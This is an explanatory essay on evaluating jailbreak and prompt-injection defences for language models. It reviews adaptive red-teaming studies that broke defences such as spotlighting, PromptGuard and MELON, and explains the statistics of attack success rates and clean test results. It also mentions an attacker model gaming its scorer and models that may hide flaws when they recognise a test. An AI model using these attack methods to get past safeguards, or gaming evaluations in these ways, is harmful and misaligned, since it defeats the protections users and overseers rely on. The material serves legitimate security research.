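Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers will prepare for the defence they face. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in a French military journal that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it cannot redesign the whole system each time the enemy captures someone who knows how it works.

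Image recognition researchers learned the same lesson in the 2010s. Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference but a program mislabels it. Many defences stopped the alterations their designers had tested but not new ones. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. Training a program on a fixed set of altered images didn't help much either. Searching for new attacks throughout training did protect the program, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

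Test results for language models also depend on what the attacker may do. The same defence can look nearly perfect against a fixed set of attacks and nearly useless against attacks adapted to it.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Nasr and colleagues later presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They work in four ways:

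- Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds wording that its designers optimised to resist jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself to resist.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate classifier to screen what goes into or comes out of the model.
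- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and raises an alarm if it fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions.

Each automated attack ran in a loop in which a program proposed an attack, scored how close it came to succeeding, kept the most promising candidates and tried again. In the search version, one language model wrote the candidates and another graded them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking model trained on its own results. A third version used the defended model's internal calculations to choose each change, but the team tried it only against RPO.

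The team ran the search attack on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The table compares this attack with the benchmark's fixed attack for two of the models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
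| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The defences missing from the table did no better where the team reported a rate. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search attack raised it to 96 per cent. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

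In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed attack never succeeded, even against the undefended model that serves as a positive control, so its 0 per cent cannot distinguish a good defence from a useless one. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, has the same problem with its static comparison. The static attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, and the paper calls a low static rate "cheaply earned".

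The adaptive columns show rough differences between the defences. Spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini but seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini. Small gaps mean little because the search varied a lot between runs. Protect AI's 81 per cent is therefore not evidence that the detector helps attackers, especially as the team had to leave some tasks out of that row.

In the test by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard, but Liu found that PIGuard caught only 2.1 per cent of AgentDojo attacks. The results may differ because Liu had set PIGuard to raise very few false alarms. In the Nasr test, adding PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 per cent, so it was probably also blocking a lot of harmless text.

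Knowing how a defence works helped the attackers, but they succeeded most of the time without that knowledge, by trying repeatedly and seeing the results. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without a description of the defence and 95 per cent of the time with one.

### What people could do

The team also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, but the organisers hid the models' names and did not say whether a defence was in place. The contestants beat all 40 challenges.

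The search program succeeded in 69 per cent of the 29 scenarios that both it and the contestants attempted. The contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, but up to 500 people worked on each scenario, while the program attempted each one once. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program. The contest is therefore better evidence for using many attackers than for using human attackers.

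Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers keep employing human red teams and tell them about every defence in the system. They want researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, then release them in a form that others can easily attack. They think a defence must survive automated attacks to count as robust, but that surviving them is not enough. Designers should therefore not build defences around these particular attacks. They also distrust automated scoring. In one run against StruQ, the attacking program learned to score highly by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

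The study does not show that every defence fails, because it left out systems in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text. The team excluded these systems, which can do fewer kinds of task, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups and eventually broke every one that relied on the model to protect itself. But a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Working out how low a leak rate this establishes requires statistical analysis, and the result covers only the secrets that the attacker was after.

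Many other defences that work outside the model have not yet been tested this way. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most of their reported security results come from static benchmarks, on which the earlier defences had near-zero attack success rates before adaptive attackers broke them.

### Fifteen attempts instead of one

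An adaptive attacker has at least two advantages over a fixed list of attacks, since it gets more attempts and can learn from each one. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured both in *Adaptive Adversaries*. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another that is doing a job such as reviewing code or sorting support tickets. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests overall.

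If the evaluators had stopped after the first round, all three defenders would have looked almost invulnerable.

| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken by round 5 | Broken by round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, a limit that the team had set to save computing time.

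In a separate experiment on three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts but hid the results of earlier ones. These attackers succeeded in none of 36 contests, whereas attackers who could see their history succeeded in 13 of 36. At least in these scenarios, learning from earlier attempts helped attackers much more than repetition alone.

When the defender could remember earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57 to 31 per cent. Their instructions wrongly said that the defender started afresh, which could have explained the fall, but with correct instructions their success rate was even lower, at 15 per cent. Being allowed to start a new conversation after each failure therefore helps an attacker, and a test that allows it measures something different from one that does not.

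The choice of attacker made a similar difference. Opus broke another copy of itself in 14.3 per cent of contests, but GPT-5.4 broke Opus in only 2.9 per cent. Jain and colleagues note that attacking models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so a low rate may partly reflect the attacker's own safeguards.

### Are these attackers too strong?

A company might reasonably object that such tests exaggerate its risk, since few criminals have a research laboratory's computers. The tests also gave attackers some unusual privileges. For example, when the search program attacked a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas someone who emails a planted instruction to a stranger's AI assistant may never learn what happened.

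The number of attempts was more modest. In the successful searches against Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, it was between 38 and 110. Anyone with an account could make that many. An attacker can also practise on their own copy of a product before sending anything to a victim.

Attackers who lack the skill to discover an attack can also reuse one that someone else found. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful sequences of inputs and replayed them against the same model. The sequences worked again in 67 per cent of trials, so one capable person can supply attacks to many others.

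The objection is right about how often attacks succeed in practice. A 90 per cent success rate for adaptive attacks does not mean that 90 per cent of the attacks a company receives will work, since many real attackers try a well-known trick once and leave. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. A company that wants to claim only that its product stops well-known tricks can support that claim with a static set of test attacks, if the set is current.

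We can infer little from such a claim about how the system would fare against a determined attacker. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. He thinks developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed. Failed attacks are more reassuring when the attackers had extra privileges, as the locksmiths did with the manufacturer's drawing.

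Static attacks have also become less informative as models improve. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising the requests almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5 per cent of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a larger gap. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against defences that static attacks rarely beat. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so it probably overstates the rate across all cases.

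### What an attack success rate measures

The success rate in the human contest depends on whether one counts challenges or submissions. Contestants beat every challenge, a success rate of 100 per cent, but when GPT-5 Mini used spotlighting, fewer than 1 per cent of the texts they submitted worked.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues explain what evaluators must settle before such a percentage means anything. Evaluators first need a threat model, which for this purpose must also define what counts as success. They then choose a sample of goals, such as a list of harmful requests. They also need a judge, a person or program that decides whether each reply meets the definition of success, and a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal into one result.

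An attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. If an attacker makes 50 attempts at one request and only the last succeeds, many studies record one success out of one. Evaluators can therefore raise the rate by allowing more attempts, without finding a better attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Measurement validity means that each reported rate accurately reflects its underlying quantity. A study can meet one condition but not the other, and a larger sample doesn't fix a failure of either.

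### One system, three percentages

Suppose every attempt against a system has a 1 per cent chance of success, whatever the goal, and the attempts are independent. The attacker fails at a goal only if every attempt fails.

| Attempts allowed per goal | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 63% |

The system is the same in every row, so a developer could truthfully advertise 1 per cent while a competitor reported 63 per cent, also truthfully.

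Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success was 33.6 per cent in ten attempts and 63 per cent in 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7 per cent chance, those figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. Some cases were probably much harder than others, so the early attempts succeeded on most of the easy ones and later attempts added less.

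The formula alone is therefore not enough to convert a single-attempt rate into a 100-attempt rate. If 2 per cent of goals always succeed on a second system and the rest never do, its rate with one attempt per goal is 2 per cent, so it looks worse than the system in the table. With 100 attempts its rate is still 2 per cent, while the other system's is 63 per cent. Which system is safer depends on how often the attacker can try, so the threat model has to specify the number of attempts.

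Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison. A 2023 study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new jailbreak method on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for an established method. The new method was allowed 392 attempts per request, while the established one was allowed only one. With 392 independent attempts, a method that works on 1 per cent of attempts would succeed at least once about 98 per cent of the time.

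Researchers repeated the experiment to see how much the result depended on the way successes were counted. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models under the original study's 49 settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words, and under two more random settings. They collected 49 replies to each request at each setting. For the 13B chat model, the success rate for a single reply stayed around 20 per cent except at the most random settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 replies complied, the rate rose as the settings became more random.

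More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it gave many others a small chance where they had practically none before. The average chance per attempt hardly changed, but the small chances add up over 49 attempts.

In another experiment, they used no jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and got at least one compliant reply to 83 per cent of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88 per cent on that model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others had stayed below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who claims a new jailbreak works should first show that it succeeds more often than sending the plain request 50 times.

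The models in these experiments are several generations old, so the rates are not evidence about current ones. But the effect of counting is arithmetic, so it applies to any model whose replies vary.

### Requests that are not harmful and judges that are wrong

Even if two evaluators count in the same way, the attack goals they test may not represent the threat. The 160 requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model can answer without doing anything dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that the earlier study had listed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case and clearly not in two, while the other seven were borderline. The earlier study's warning about jailbreaks in this category, where it had reported its highest success rates, was therefore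 poorly supported.

The judge can also make equally safe systems look different. Let *a* be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share *h* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of failures as successes, the reported rate will on average be

*h* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. For the first system, the judge recognises 76 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46 per cent. For the second, it recognises 90 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30 per cent of failed ones, so the reported rate is 60 per cent. The judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors caused the difference between the reported rates.

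Jain and colleagues' results show how a scoring rule can change a ranking. Under their main rule, a failure was usually a forbidden output in a particular part of the reply. Opus had 25 failures in 315 contests, and GPT-5.4 had 30. Under a broader rule that also counted protected text elsewhere, including in refusals, Opus had 48 failures and GPT-5.4 had 34. Neither difference is statistically significant, so it is safest not to rank the two models on these totals.

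### When two systems may be ranked

An attack success rate supports the claim that one system is safer than another if the evaluators can show five things:

- They used one definition of success, and goals from the same source.
- The attackers had the same permissions against both systems, including the same access, time and opportunity to learn.
- They counted the same number of attempts per goal.
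- They checked the judge's errors separately for each system and corrected for any important difference.
- The gap is larger than chance would explain.

Attackers can have the same permissions against two systems without using the same attacks. When Jain and colleagues replayed inputs that had beaten Gemini, the inputs worked in 84 of 114 trials against Gemini but in only 6 against GPT-5.4. A benchmark built from those inputs would make GPT-5.4 look far safer, partly because nobody had designed them to beat it. A fairer comparison would give attackers an equal budget to develop new attacks against each system. It would also use several attackers, because the same attacker may be much better at beating one system than the other.

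Two systems can be compared under unequal conditions if the inequality works against the conclusion. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that attackers succeeded against its Opus 5 model 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1 per cent of the time with a single attempt. More attempts can only raise the success rate, so Opus 5 did better on a harder test. When attackers also had 15 attempts against Sol, they succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but a tenfold gap on the same benchmark is good evidence that Opus 5 resists this kind of attack better.

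The ranking may not carry over to other tasks, because even a single model's results can vary widely with the environment it works in. VentureBeat reports that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 per cent of the time, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards.

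Two systems can also have opposite weaknesses. In a larger follow-up by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 revealed a previous user's password in 38 of 60 contests, compared with 12 for Gemini. In another scenario, a rejected author invented new reviewers' scores to get a paper accepted. Gemini accepted it in 47 of 60 contests and Opus in none. Averaging the two scenarios would favor Opus, but a buyer who needs to protect passwords and one who needs to referee papers should choose different models.

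## What does it prove when a test finds nothing?

Testers can compare two systems by how often each one failed, but when they find no failures at all, they have to work out how much that result proves. Medicine has a standard method for this, because drug trials often end without a single case of the side effect doctors feared.

### How high the failure rate could still be

Suppose testers draw prompts at random from a large collection, and the system fails on a share *p* of that collection. The chance that one prompt causes no failure is 1 − *p*. If the prompts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all cause no failure is

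(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If failures are independent, a system that fails on 1 per cent of such prompts has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing all 520, while a system that fails on 0.1 per cent has a 59 per cent chance. A test that finds no failures therefore almost rules out the higher failure rate but not the lower one.

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

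*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a test of 520 prompts finds no failures, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.57 per cent, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. But that rate would still mean about 5,700 failures in a million similar requests.

Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* for samples larger than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975 and that drug regulators require it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* instead recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit for 520 clean prompts rises to 0.88 per cent.

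The error bars that AI evaluators usually report are useless when a test finds no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results. A test without failures has no variation, so the error bar shrinks to zero, as if the testers had proved that the system never fails. One alternative the paper recommends is a Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely before the test. For 520 clean prompts, it also gives an upper limit of 0.57 per cent. By the same calculation, if the testers repeated the test with 520 new prompts, the chance of a second clean result would be only about 50 per cent.

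### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

The upper limit shows which failure rates remain plausible. How much a clean result should raise our confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result if the system is unsafe divided by the chance of one if the system is acceptable. The odds that the system is unsafe after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

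Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, applied this to AI red-teaming in July 2026. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old, but a laboratory can use it to calculate, before a test, what it could justifiably claim if the test found no failures. In the main examples, an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one.

Suppose an unsafe system fails on 1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 per cent. The chance of seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 0.54 per cent for the unsafe system and 7.4 per cent for the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.073. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 7 per cent. If the failure rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. At 0.01 and 0.005 per cent, it stays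 close to 50 per cent.

The table gives the number of independent prompts, all without a failure, that would reduce the odds by a given factor.

| Failure rate of the unsafe system | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

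How much someone needs a test to reduce the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator might think that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If the regulator also starts from even odds, it needs a hundredfold reduction.

Kaur assumes that evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. Even then, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a system is unsafe if an unsafe system would fail less than about once in 72,000 prompts. For such rare harms, Kaur advises regulators to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. A laboratory that could run a million prompts would lower this threshold to one in 720,000, but the largest of the eight public test sets in the paper has only 2,100 prompts. Nobody knows whether dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons is rare enough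 to fall below the threshold.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts, this happens when the unsafe system's failure rate is above about 0.13 per cent. The finding is correct, but a single failure counts against the system only if that rate is below about 0.27 per cent. Above that, an unsafe system would probably have failed more often, so a single failure also counts in the system's favour. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, a clean result provides 0.75 bits in favour of safety, and exactly one failure provides 0.25 bits against it. At 1 per cent, where Kaur calculates that the clean result is 1.4 times as strong, both results are evidence for the safer hypothesis.

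For rare harms, by contrast, a failure carries more evidence than a clean result. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it carries 266 times as much.

### When 520 prompts are fewer than 520 trials

These calculations assume that every prompt is an independent trial, but people who write benchmarks often produce many prompts from one template. For example, ten prompts might ask for ten different dangerous recipes, each disguised as a bedtime story. A safeguard that detects the disguise will probably block all ten, so testing the other nine adds little information after the first.

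Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing 520 by 1.9 leaves the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate roughly doubles, to 1.1 per cent. With 25 prompts per template, only about 153 remain. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model of the correlation where it matters.

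Correcting for the correlation is harder when a test finds no failures, because testers estimate the correlation from the pattern of failures. They have to estimate it another way, for instance by running the same prompts on a weaker system.

Testers can also confuse the share of prompts that produce a bad reply with the share of replies that are bad. Anthropic sampled five replies from its Claude 2 model to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four of the prompts had produced a bad reply. Kaur calculates that the share of such prompts is probably between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But nobody can work out the share of bad replies, which is what users would experience, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were bad.

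The difference between attempts and trials is greatest for adaptive attacks. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the prompts all follow from the same ideas. A second trial requires a different operator, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing from the first. The program-code filter mentioned earlier let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, the leak rate would be at most 0.02 per cent. But they came from an adaptive attacker, so there were fewer independent trials and the true limit is higher.

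### Would the test have found the flaw?

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises doctors who read that a trial found no side effects to ask how many patients took part and for how long, and also how thoroughly the investigators looked. For a red team, thoroughness can be expressed as two probabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system, which may still fail occasionally. The likelihood ratio after *n* independent campaigns without a failure is

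[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose an adversarial campaign has a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure in an unsafe system and a 10 per cent chance in an acceptable one. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence if an unsafe system failed on 0.1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 per cent.

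Now suppose *q*₁ is still 0.9 but *q*₀ is 0.85, perhaps because the judge counts trivial lapses as failures. Each clean campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by only a third, and five of them provide 2.92 bits, less than a single campaign did in the previous example. The attack success rate against unsafe systems is 90 per cent in both cases, so that rate alone does not determine how much evidence a clean result provides. The evidence depends on discrimination, meaning how sharply the test separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones. Kaur's probabilities are illustrations, not measurements of any real red team.

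A positive control estimates *q*₁. The fixed attack that Nasr and colleagues used on GPT-5 Mini failed even against the undefended model, so its estimated *q*₁ is close to zero.

A few controls leave a lot of uncertainty about *q*₁. If a team runs five campaigns against systems with known flaws and succeeds every time, the reasoning behind the rule of three shows only that *q*₁ is probably above 55 per cent, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. If *q*₁ is 55 per cent and *q*₀ is 0.1, a clean campaign provides one bit instead of 3.17. The control also has to resemble the real target. A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that recognises a test may hide a flaw that the control would show.

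*q*₀ is harder to estimate because doing so requires systems known to be acceptable. When no good estimate exists, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which gives a cautious figure for the test's discrimination.

Repeating a good campaign helps less than the formula suggests if the campaigns all miss the same flaws. With the more favourable probabilities, five clean campaigns should reduce the odds about 59,000-fold. But suppose *q*₁ is 0.9 because the team always finds nine kinds of flaw out of ten and never finds the tenth. If its first campaign misses a flaw, the next four will miss it too. Testing by a second team with different skills would then add more evidence than any number of repeats.

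### The average input and the worst one

Even with a perfect judge and independent prompts, the upper limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose there are a million possible prompts and exactly one of them always defeats the safeguard. A test of 520 randomly chosen prompts would find no failures 99.95 per cent of the time. The average failure rate is one in a million, and ordinary users would hardly ever enter the prompt that works. But an attacker who found it would succeed every time and could share it.

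Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless there is some reason to think the two are linked. To see how different distributions can be, Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary users, though, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent attackers.

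Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to disguise it. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful reply was 0.02 per cent with the original wording and 45 per cent with the worst rewording.

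Sampling many answers to the same request has a similar effect. Angell and colleagues also sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of them when it produced only its most likely answer. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. A test that tries each prompt once would have missed nearly all of these failures.

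### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate the rate of rare failures without running millions of tests. A model that refuses a request may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying with it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that measures this chance for every request in a small sample, then uses the ten highest values to fit a line showing how the risk grows with sample size. Extending the line predicts the risk from the most dangerous request in a much larger set.

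One study used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of its misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The study assumed that the later requests came from the same source as the sample and that attackers did not adapt.

The method can fail badly if the sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The line describes only the kinds of request in the sample, so fitting it more carefully cannot reveal a missing kind. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training models to fail more predictably, which made the forecasts far more accurate in two artificial settings.

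Angell and colleagues made their estimates with another approach, importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collected its harmful replies, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version produces a reply 1,000 times as often as the original, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators cannot use it on commercial models.

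In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift effort towards partial replies that seem to be heading for a failure, but they too need the model's internal signals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends such estimates to models whose internals are hidden. Its results, from ten open-weight and two frontier models, cover excessive use of computing resources but not dangerous advice.

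*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) forecasts how often attackers will succeed if they can try many times. It models how the chance of success varies from one request to another. Without that information, a single-attempt success rate can't be converted into a 100-attempt rate.

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem of unrepresentative prompts by using real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared these forecasts with the actual rates. Most were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating, predicted to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, that occurred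 35.2 times. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better where the rates had changed substantially.

Williams and colleagues expected to notice new kinds of misbehaviour at rates as low as about 3 in 100,000, and they still recommend traditional stress tests for rarer dangers. All these methods let testers learn more from a given number of samples, but they mostly estimate how a model will treat a stream of requests that resembles past ones, not how it will treat someone searching for the worst request.

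### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic ran two trials of the same kind of safeguard, a set of classifiers that block dangerous requests and replies. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what is allowed. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They found none in the first trial but broke through in the second.

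*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial of a prototype. Anthropic's web post of the same name (2025) adds the results of a public trial that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025.

| | Prototype trial | Public trial |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active testers | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
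| Forbidden questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

The figure of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they say the estimate may be too high because it relies on testers' own reports. In the public trial, the safeguard held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

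The prototype may not have had the same weakness, because the systems differed. The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to use but probably also meant that it stopped more attacks. Anthropic then developed an improved version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without classifiers, and the public trial appears to have used this newer design.

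The public trial also gave attackers more help. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while testers of the prototype mostly got feedback on one submission and could then retry once. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses.

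But two equally strong systems could easily have produced these different results, because the prototype's null result is weaker evidence than the number of hours makes it seem. Hours are not independent trials. If each of the 183 active testers counts as one campaign, the upper limit on the share of similar testers who would find a universal jailbreak is 1.6 per cent. In the public trial, one participant in 339 found one, or 0.3 per cent. If each of the prototype's testers had the same chance of success, there would be a 58 per cent chance that all 183 failed. Even if we count by hours, at the public trial's rate of one success per 3,700 hours, there would be a 28 per cent chance of no success in the prototype's 4,720 hours.

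A small success rate per tester is less reassuring than it looks, because one person can publish a universal jailbreak for everyone else to use. If one in 339 people succeeds, the chance that at least one of a thousand attackers will succeed is about 95 per cent.

Whether the prototype trial found "nothing" depends on what counts as a failure. Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Testers did find such jailbreaks. Of the 113 reports Sharma and colleagues received, nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

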